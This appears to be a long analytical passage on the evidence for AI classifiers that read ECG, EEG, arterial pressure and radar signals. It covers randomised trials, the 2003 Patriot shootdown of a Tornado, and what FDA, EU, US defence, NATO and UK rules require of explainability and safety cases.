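A second Taiwanese network predicts death instead of a particular disease. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 15,965 patients of 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The August 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found no other randomised trial that showed fewer deaths as its main result.

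The alert gave the doctor very little information. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Applying an artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiographic system for reducing mortality*, it contained a warning that the patient's ECG indicated a high risk of mortality, a request to attend to the patient intensively, and links to the ECG and the prediction, but nothing about what the patient might die of. One of the researchers told the American Heart Association, for *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), that nobody knew what doctors should do after such an alert, so the team asked them to take it seriously and decide on the care themselves.

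In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol puts the benefit at 7 deaths avoided per 100 flagged patients and names the unknown mechanism as the trial's main limitation. About a tenth of patients had scores high enough for an alert, so this benefit equals about 0.7 deaths avoided per 100 patients overall, the whole difference between the two groups. Among flagged patients, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a large relative drop that is probably based on about twenty deaths. It accounts for only 2.2 of the 7 deaths avoided, so most of them were not cardiac, which narrows down the mechanism a little.

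The researchers also found that the score correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and a standard early warning score that hospitals calculate from vital signs. In the group without alerts, a high score also predicted death from cancer and from sepsis. The score seems to reflect how ill a patient is in general. The alert may work by sending a doctor back to the bedside, and flagged patients did receive more intensive care.

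If so, alerts from a simpler score might have saved as many lives. Lin, Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because the control group received no alerts. A third group with alerts from the early warning score would have shown whether the network contributed anything beyond what nurses already measure. It would also have been an easy way to explain the network, since a doctor who knows that a score mostly reflects age and vital signs knows roughly when to ignore it. Several of the researchers may profit if other hospitals use the algorithm, which is another reason for an independent trial.

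An unexplained alert is less of a problem when the doctor can check it at once. In another Taiwanese trial listed in the review of cardiovascular trials, a network monitored the ECGs of 43,234 patients for a type of heart attack that raises part of the trace just after the QRS complex. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. A cardiologist can accept or reject such a warning within seconds by looking at the trace.

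### Liver disease, stethoscopes and alerts nobody uses

The DULCE trial (2026) tested a network that screens ECGs for advanced liver disease. Of the findings tested in these trials, this is the hardest for a doctor to check on the trace. *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis* (Boateng and Duong, 2026) summarises the results for 15,596 adults under 98 care teams. Within 180 days, doctors newly diagnosed advanced liver disease in 1.0% of patients with the network and 0.5% without it. Among flagged patients, the figures were 4.4% and 1.1%. The email alert gave a positive or negative result, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the trial registration, *A Study to Detect Advanced Liver Disease Via AI-enabled Electrocardiogram*.

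Doctors who doubted an alert could check it with liver tests, so they may have had less need for an explanation. But this also makes the result hard to attribute to the network. Boateng and Duong estimate that 2% to 5% of adults have advanced liver disease, much of it undiagnosed, so alerts for the same number of randomly chosen patients would also have led to more liver tests and more diagnoses. Many doctors ignored the alerts, so the true rate of disease among flagged patients may be well above 4.4%, and the network may have chosen well. Checking whether it did would require testing a random sample of the patients it did not flag.

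In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive or not receive a stethoscope that records heart sounds and 15 seconds of single-lead ECG. Three algorithms use the recordings to give yes-or-no results for low ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation and heart valve disease. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices that received the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the other practices (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the trial found no measurable difference.

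The practices had 701,933 registered patients and recorded only 12,725 examinations with the device. Patients examined with it had more diagnoses, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Doctors are more likely to use a special stethoscope when they already suspect a heart problem, so those patients would have had more diagnoses anyway. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* still leads with the claim that the device finds heart conditions faster and more often.

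### EEG networks: accurate, with no trial of their effect

The evidence that SCORE-AI, the network that sorts EEGs into normal and several kinds of abnormal, is accurate is much stronger than the evidence that it is useful. Besides the 100 EEGs that eleven specialists read independently, its developers tested it on 9,785 routine EEGs from one centre. Ryvlin and colleagues report that it agreed with the original readings about as well as experts agree with each other. Researchers also tested the unchanged network on EEGs from 104 patients in another region, recorded with different equipment. It did as well as the experts when judged against the diagnosis that emerged from medical records and follow-up. This is a better standard than expert opinion, since a network that copies the experts' habits would also copy their mistakes.

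*Rewiring the brain* (Kahlon, Umasuthan and Debnath, 2026) compares SCORE-AI with the consensus of three experts on another test set, which had only 60 EEGs, half of them with epileptiform discharges. SCORE-AI's specificity was 90% against the experts' 73.3%, and its sensitivity was 86.7% against their 93.3%, so it raised five fewer false alarms and missed two more cases. A false positive can lead to years of unnecessary medication and a missed case to an untreated seizure, so whether the network or the experts did better depends on what happens after the EEG is read. The external patients were also mostly over 15, although the developers intended the network for anyone older than three months.

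A commercial EEG reader now includes SCORE-AI, with approval in the US, the EU and Australia. Ryvlin and colleagues, who include some of SCORE-AI's developers, still call for prospective studies of its effect in clinics. Without such studies, it is unknown whether neurologists who use SCORE-AI make better decisions or notice when it is wrong.

Intensive care is a harder setting because an EEG may run for days. Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026) describes plans to monitor hundreds of beds with a foundation model from the company Piramidal. When the model detects a seizure, the patient's EEG will appear on a large central screen, where a technologist will confirm or reclassify the detection. Summary reports link every event to the raw trace, which lets an expert check each detection directly but doesn't explain the model.

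The evidence so far is a pilot on old recordings. The clinic reports about 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but it describes the second figure as nine out of ten flagged events being real seizures, which is positive predictive value, not specificity. The difference is large in continuous monitoring. If a model judged each minute separately with 90% specificity, it would raise about 144 false alarms a day for a patient with no seizures. The planned workflow also shows people only what the model has flagged, which the clinic expects to cut review from two or three hours to 10 to 15 minutes. A technologist who no longer reads the whole recording is unlikely to find the one seizure in ten that the model misses, and explanations of the flagged events can't help with that.

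### A blood pressure score and a simpler rule

The Hypotension Prediction Index shows how a simple comparison can reveal what a score has learned. This commercial score warns that the blood pressure of a patient under anaesthesia or in intensive care is about to fall dangerously low. Edwards Lifesciences developed it and sold that part of its business to the medical technology company BD in 2024. The monitor reads the pressure wave in an artery many times a second, computes features from the shape of each beat, and combines them into a number from 0 to 100. It sounds an alarm at 85. The formula is a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum as a probe, and is far simpler than an ECG network. But it is just as opaque to an anaesthetist, because Edwards kept the exact features and weights secret.

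Feras Hatib and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. They trained it on recordings from 1,334 patients and tested it on 204 others. They defined hypotension as a mean arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The method predicted episodes with an AUROC of 0.97 five minutes ahead and 0.95 fifteen minutes ahead.

In 2022, Enevoldsen and Vistisen criticized how the researchers had chosen the comparison cases. The recordings without hypotension came from long stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. This excluded patients who stayed at 70 mmHg without getting worse, so a reading of 70 in the selected data could come only from someone about to become hypotensive. If 100 patients have a pressure of 70 mmHg and 30 of them later fall below 65, a rule that raises the alarm at 70 is right 30% of the time. If the test excludes the 70 patients who stay stable, the same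 rule is right 100% of the time.

A score can therefore do well under this selection by tracking the current pressure, which is already on the screen. Comparing the index with an ordinary alarm set a little above 65 tests whether it does more than that, and requires neither the secret formula nor a heatmap. In 2024, Mulder and colleagues made this comparison in patients having non-cardiac surgery and found that an alarm on mean pressure in the low seventies predicted hypotension as well as the index did. The result suggests that whatever the index extracts from the shape of the wave adds little to the number an anaesthetist can already see, though it doesn't prove that the index ignores the shape.

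In 2020, Davies and colleagues found that the index predicted hypotension better than recent changes in pressure did. That is a weak comparison, because a patient whose pressure has been steady at 66 mmHg is in danger despite showing no change. In 2024, Davies and colleagues, including researchers from Edwards, responded to criticism of the index with a new validation that followed patients forward in time and included the middle range. The index still performed well, which rebuts the claim that its accuracy came entirely from selection. The more important objection, that the index may be no better than a plain pressure alarm, remains unanswered because such an alarm can also perform well on this kind of test.

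Trials of the index have had mixed results. In a randomised trial of 68 surgical patients in Amsterdam, Wijnberge and colleagues reported in 2020 that those whose anaesthetists used the index had a median of 8 minutes of hypotension, compared with nearly 33 for the others. The same year, Maheshwari and colleagues found no difference among 214 patients in Cleveland, where anaesthetists often didn't act on the alarms. In 2025, Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues reported that using the index did not significantly reduce kidney injury among 917 patients having abdominal surgery in Spain. Kidney injury is one of the main harms that doctors hope to prevent by avoiding low blood pressure.

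The Amsterdam result is encouraging, but only the anaesthetists with the index had instructions to treat early. An alarm at 72 mmHg with the same instructions might have worked just as well. Like the trial of mortality alerts, this trial had no group that received a simple warning.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. This is the most informative public case from defence, although it involved no neural network. The Patriot system sorted radar tracks by written rules, which engineers could read and change. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

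The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. Its rules compared a track's flight path and other characteristics with those of such missiles. The rules were broad because they had to cover the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards the airfield. The board thought the rules should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

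The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile heading towards them. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic and had to talk to headquarters by radio through another unit. They had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track once the Tornado's flight path changed.

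The board recommended changing the classification rules, the rules for firing in self-defence and the crews' training. It also recommended studying why the Tornado's identification equipment could fail. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Experiments on automation bias measure this kind of trust. The task force wanted operators to have more control and better information from other sensors.

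The task force also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and that there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile. With that ratio, even a very low rate of misclassification puts friendly aircraft in danger. The same kind of imbalance causes false positives in ECG screening, but there a doctor can check with an ultrasound scan before doing anything irreversible.

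Readable rules didn't prevent the accident, though they might have if someone had compared them beforehand with the flight path of a landing aircraft. An explanation on the display probably wouldn't have helped much. A message that the track was descending fast towards the radar would have described the rule accurately and made the threat more convincing. The crew needed independent information about which aircraft were in the area.

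The written criteria did make the inquiry easier, because the board could compare the Tornado's descent with them and identify the fault. After an accident with a learned classifier, investigators would have to reconstruct the radar signal, alter it in many ways and see which changes affected the classifier's output. This method has the same difficulties as counterfactuals and signal-removal experiments.

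### What secrecy leaves unknown

No comparable public inquiry appears to exist for a neural network that reads radar. The closest thing to a public test result is an anecdote from a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force, reported by Defense One in 2021, about an experimental target-recognition program. Its developers had trained it on data showing a missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on data from another sensor showing several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was around 90%.

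This fits Shaya's finding that radar classifiers fail at viewing angles missing from their training data, and suggests the problem also occurs outside academic benchmarks. However, Simpson didn't identify the program or give the number of test images, and the report doesn't establish that the sensors were radars. Outsiders can't check whether the angle, the new sensor or the number of missiles caused the failure.

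The lack of public inquiries may mean that learned radar classifiers don't yet make decisions that could cause such an accident, that they make them safely, or that investigators have kept their reports secret. Armed forces have a good reason for secrecy, since a published list of the angles and terrains at which a classifier fails would help an opponent hide from it. But secrecy also keeps the public from knowing how often such systems misclassify friendly vehicles, whether anyone tests them on ground that was absent from the training data, what operators see besides a label, and how often they overrule it. An outsider can work out from a few percentages published for EAGLE that the extra scans were worth doing, but no such figures are available for radar classifiers in service.

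## What regulators and defence ministries require

None of the main American, European or NATO rules explicitly requires developers to show which signal features a network has learned to use. Medical regulators mostly want evidence of accuracy, a description of how the developer trained and tested the network, and instructions that help users interpret its output. Defence ministries want testing, auditable records and trained operators. Several of the texts contain words such as "explainable" and "understandable", but their drafters usually did not specify how much a person must understand.

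### Software that lets doctors check its reasoning

In the United States, the most detailed official demand for an explanation applies to software that doesn't read signals at all. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software has to meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The current version of this guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is final but not binding. The criteria are:

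1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system".
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

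An ECG network fails the first criterion because the FDA counts ECG waveforms and QRS complexes as patterns. Software that uses them to detect abnormal rhythms or structural abnormalities remains a device. An EEG network would fail for the same reason. Making either network interpretable wouldn't exempt it from device regulation.

The first criterion concerns the input, so it can separate two programs that give nearly the same answer. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, discuss software that identifies possible heart attacks from blood tests and the changes noted on an ECG report. They classify it as a device because it gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision, but they don't fault it under the first criterion. The simplest model that Hughes and colleagues built for low ejection fraction needs only five ordinary measurements. If it took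 them from an existing ECG report, it might pass the first criterion too. The decision it supports is less urgent, but the model could still fail the third criterion by giving a single diagnosis. Even then, FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if that diagnosis is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other criteria.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe the general method, the data and the validation results in plain language, and that the software point out missing or corrupted inputs for each patient. FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline. A weighted sum of named measurements could show this easily, but a heatmap could not, because it marks only where the evidence is.

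Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, however good its explanations, because FDA considers it unlikely that professionals would have time to review them. The Patriot crew had the same problem, with about a minute to decide. FDA also notes that automation bias can lead people either to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because no advice came. An explanation attached to an alarm can help only with the first error, since the second occurs when there is no alarm.

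### What the makers of ECG and EEG devices disclose

Makers bring many devices to the US market by showing that the devices are substantially equivalent to existing ones. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a device with AI can be equivalent to one without it if, among other things, both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A maker can meet this standard with evidence of how well the network performs, without knowing what its hidden layers compute.

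That document is a draft from January 2025. FDA listed finishing it as a second-tier goal for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the draft was still unfinished in October 2026, when FDA made it a top priority for the next twelve months.

The draft acknowledges that many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may have no plausible biological mechanism. To address this, the labelling should describe the device's inputs, the model's general design, the training data, the known limitations and the accuracy, with confidence intervals. It should also break accuracy down by patient group, site and recording equipment. The breakdown by equipment could expose some of the shortcuts that Mussabayeva and colleagues studied. If a network uses the ECG machine as a clue to the diagnosis, its accuracy will be higher across all machines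 than within any one of them, because the clue is the same for every patient recorded on a given machine.

FDA's draft guidance includes heatmaps as an example of a display that users can switch on or off. Under the draft, makers should describe how such settings might affect users' decisions, though an experiment with users would be stronger evidence. FDA also suggests summarising a device on a "model card" and cites research indicating that these cards increase trust and understanding, though more trust isn't always beneficial.

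The FDA's transparency principles, published with the Canadian and British device regulators in 2024, are also voluntary. They call for clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. A manufacturer that doesn't know its network's logic can therefore still follow the principles by communicating the other information.

Updating a device can also make explanations of its network out of date. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), sets out how makers can get planned changes to an AI device approved in advance. A plan could allow retraining as long as the new network passes the same accuracy tests. But retraining often changes heatmaps and dictionary entries, so anyone who relied on an explanation of the old network would have to repeat the analysis for the new one.

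FDA publishes a summary of most devices it authorises. FDA's draft guidance recommends that these summaries name the type of model, describe the data and show how the maker kept test data separate from training data, but makers may leave out trade secrets. The summary for Anumana's low-ejection-fraction software, which FDA cleared in 2023, describes the input as a ten-second, twelve-lead ECG and gives a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%. It does not identify which parts of the waveform the network uses. Summaries for EEG software such as Persyst state that the product gives no diagnostic conclusion about the patient, which makes the doctor responsible for interpreting its output. In 2025, a review in *npj Digital Medicine* scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices for transparency, and the average score was 3.3 out of 17.

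FDA may see more than the public does. For the class of devices that includes the Hypotension Prediction Index, its rules require the maker to submit a full technical description of the software, including any proprietary algorithm, so the regulator can examine a formula that the anaesthetist using the device can't. For a neural network, that description would consist largely of weights that the maker doesn't know how to interpret either.

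### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, which covers most software that diagnoses patients from an ECG or EEG. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe any technical features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable".

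Article 14 requires a design that enables the people overseeing the system to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

The words "where applicable" favour reading these articles as not requiring reasons for each result. A hospital could interpret a positive result appropriately if it knew from the instructions that about 30% of positives are correct and that an ultrasound scan is recommended. A stricter reading would require reasons, because a doctor can't fully interpret a positive result without knowing what caused it. Neither reading requires anyone to identify what the hidden layers represent.

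Showing that oversight works would require evidence from users, such as a test of how often they reject wrong outputs. Research on ECG explanations rarely provides it. In *Addressing Explainability, Transparency and Interpretability Requirements of AI Models for ECG Analysis*, Nguifo, Zago and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and found that 80% of the models used heatmaps or other methods applied after training. Only 42% of the articles addressed human oversight, and fewer than 25% compared the model with one that offered no explanation. A maker who added a heatmap to satisfy Article 14 would have little published evidence that it helps people oversee the network.

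Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in certain decisions that harm them, and of the main elements of those decisions. But it applies only to uses on a separate list in the Act, which includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary diagnosis. A patient whose doctor decided against an ultrasound because of an ECG network's low score would therefore usually have no such right. Even in triage, a hospital could probably comply by saying that the score was below a threshold and that a nurse had confirmed the decision.

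Articles 13 and 14 will not bind the makers of medical devices until 2 August 2028. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

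The duties may be narrower by then. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Commission can now limit specific requirements of the Act where the law for a type of product, such as medical devices, already provides equivalent protection. The new law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", according to the European Parliament's summary. This should matter little for diagnostic software, which is usually a regulated product in its own right.

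The AI Act doesn't cover systems developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A radar classifier built only for an air force is therefore exempt, but if its maker also sold it to a civilian coastguard, that use could fall under the Act.

### Weapons rules in the United States

The main US policy on learned software in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select and attack targets on their own and weapons whose software identifies possible targets for an operator who decides whether to fire. A radar classifier in either kind of weapon falls under the directive, but one used only for surveillance may not.

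The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons' interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and their technologies and data sources must be "explainable by relevant personnel". The last requirement comes closest to demanding interpretability, but the directive doesn't specify who has to explain what. An engineer who knew which radar images had trained a classifier, how it performed in tests and where it failed could arguably satisfy it without knowing what any hidden value represents. The directive is more specific about testing, which must be realistic and continue after changes to the system.

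Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They don't have to review weapons in which an operator chooses the target, or supervised systems, such as Patriot batteries, that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. So some of the systems whose operators have the least time to question a classification are exempt from this review, though they must still be tested.

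The 2023 version is longer than the 2012 original but hardly more restrictive. Breaking Defense describes its main additions as a set of ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public.

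The update could fill two gaps that matter for radar. First, the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out. A protocol could require tests on terrain and at viewing angles that were absent from the training data, where Shaya's networks failed. Second, the directive may not cover surveillance classifiers that supply targets to a separate weapon. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system, which could bring these classifiers under the directive.

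According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum also directs departments to ensure that no company or other outside body can, without prior approval, modify an AI system that US forces depend on. This would help keep test results valid, because a supplier couldn't replace a tested classifier with an untested one without anyone noticing.

### NATO and the United Kingdom

NATO adopted a principle of explainability and traceability in 2021 as part of its first AI strategy. It calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent" through review methods, sources and procedures, along with verification and validation by NATO or its members. A network that nobody can interpret could satisfy all of these if people document and test it well. The principle is a political commitment, and no public NATO document appears to set a test that a radar classifier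 has to pass.

British policy is more explicit about networks that are hard to explain. The Ministry of Defence's ethical principles, published in 2022, require that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to achieve this. The ministry accepts that some learned systems are hard to explain fully, and in such cases it must be able to audit "either the systems or their outputs" well enough to satisfy those accountable. Auditing outputs is a form of testing and requires no access to a network's hidden layers.

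The ministry turned these principles into instructions for its projects in November 2024 with JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. The understanding they require depends on a person's role, and can include knowing where a system should not be used and how it fails. Such knowledge may be more useful to a radar operator than a heatmap. An operator who knew that a classifier's training data showed some vehicles only from shallow angles would have reason to doubt its output when the radar was pointing steeply down.

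### A safety case for an ECG alarm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British defence projects have long had to produce one. The FDA recommended safety cases for infusion pumps in 2014, while in its draft on AI devices it asks for a risk management file, which partly overlaps with a safety case. Safety cases are a good place for interpretability evidence because the people writing them have to say which claim each piece of evidence supports.

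Suppose a hospital wants to use a network that reads the ECG on bedside monitors and sounds an alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. The overall claim might be that the alarm is safe on this ward, with these monitors, as an addition to the existing alarms. The argument could rest on four narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm misses at most 1% of episodes | Tests on patients and hospitals absent from training | Too few episodes, or patients unlike those on the ward |
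| The network responds to the rhythm, whatever the monitor or pacemaker | Tests on recordings with the pacing spikes erased or the monitor's filter changed | Unrealistic edits, or cues that nobody tested |
| Nurses act on true alarms and recognise false ones | A simulation that includes wrong alarms | A simulation with only correct alarms |
| The ward would notice a drop in accuracy | Regular expert review of a sample of all recordings | A review of flagged recordings only |

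The first claim needs more data than one might expect. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent episodes would be 0.99ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the hospital needs this chance to be at most 0.05:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

The hospital would therefore need 299 episodes without a miss. A ward with two episodes a week would take almost three years to collect them, and longer if several came from the same patient, since those wouldn't be independent. In principle, the hospital would need another 299 episodes for patients with pacemakers, and another 299 after buying new monitors.

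Interpretability evidence could reduce this burden by supporting the second claim. If the hospital replaced its monitors, the developer could apply the new monitor's filter to the 299 recorded episodes and run the network again. If every alarm still sounded, the old results would be much more relevant to the new monitors. If 20 alarms disappeared, the miss rate on the altered recordings would be about 7%, and the hospital would have to restrict the alarm to the old monitors or have the network retrained. This test shows whether the network depends on something the hospital is about to change, but not what the hidden layers represent.

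A heatmap would add little here, because highlighting a QRS complex wouldn't show whether the network is sensitive to the monitor's filter. Probes and dictionary entries would be more useful than a heatmap for deciding what to test. If a dictionary entry responded to pacing spikes and contributed strongly to the alarm score, the developer would have good reason to erase the spikes and see whether the alarm stopped.

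Even if editing a signal has no effect on the network's output, the network may still rely on cues that the edits didn't test. The safety case should therefore list the cues tested, so that a reviewer can suggest others.

For a radar classifier, the second claim would be that it recognises the vehicle regardless of the ground and viewing angle. An author would need evidence from experiments like Shaya's. The networks in those experiments failed in new scenes, so the claim would be false for them.

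A safety case can also become a search for evidence that a system is safe. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, and that the people preparing it had already assumed the Nimrod was safe. A team that assumes an ECG network is sound could make the same mistake by trying a dozen heatmap methods and including only the picture that looks most sensible. To prevent this, a hospital could require the team to choose the method and the pass mark before seeing any results, and could pay outside testers to look for recordings on which the alarm fails.
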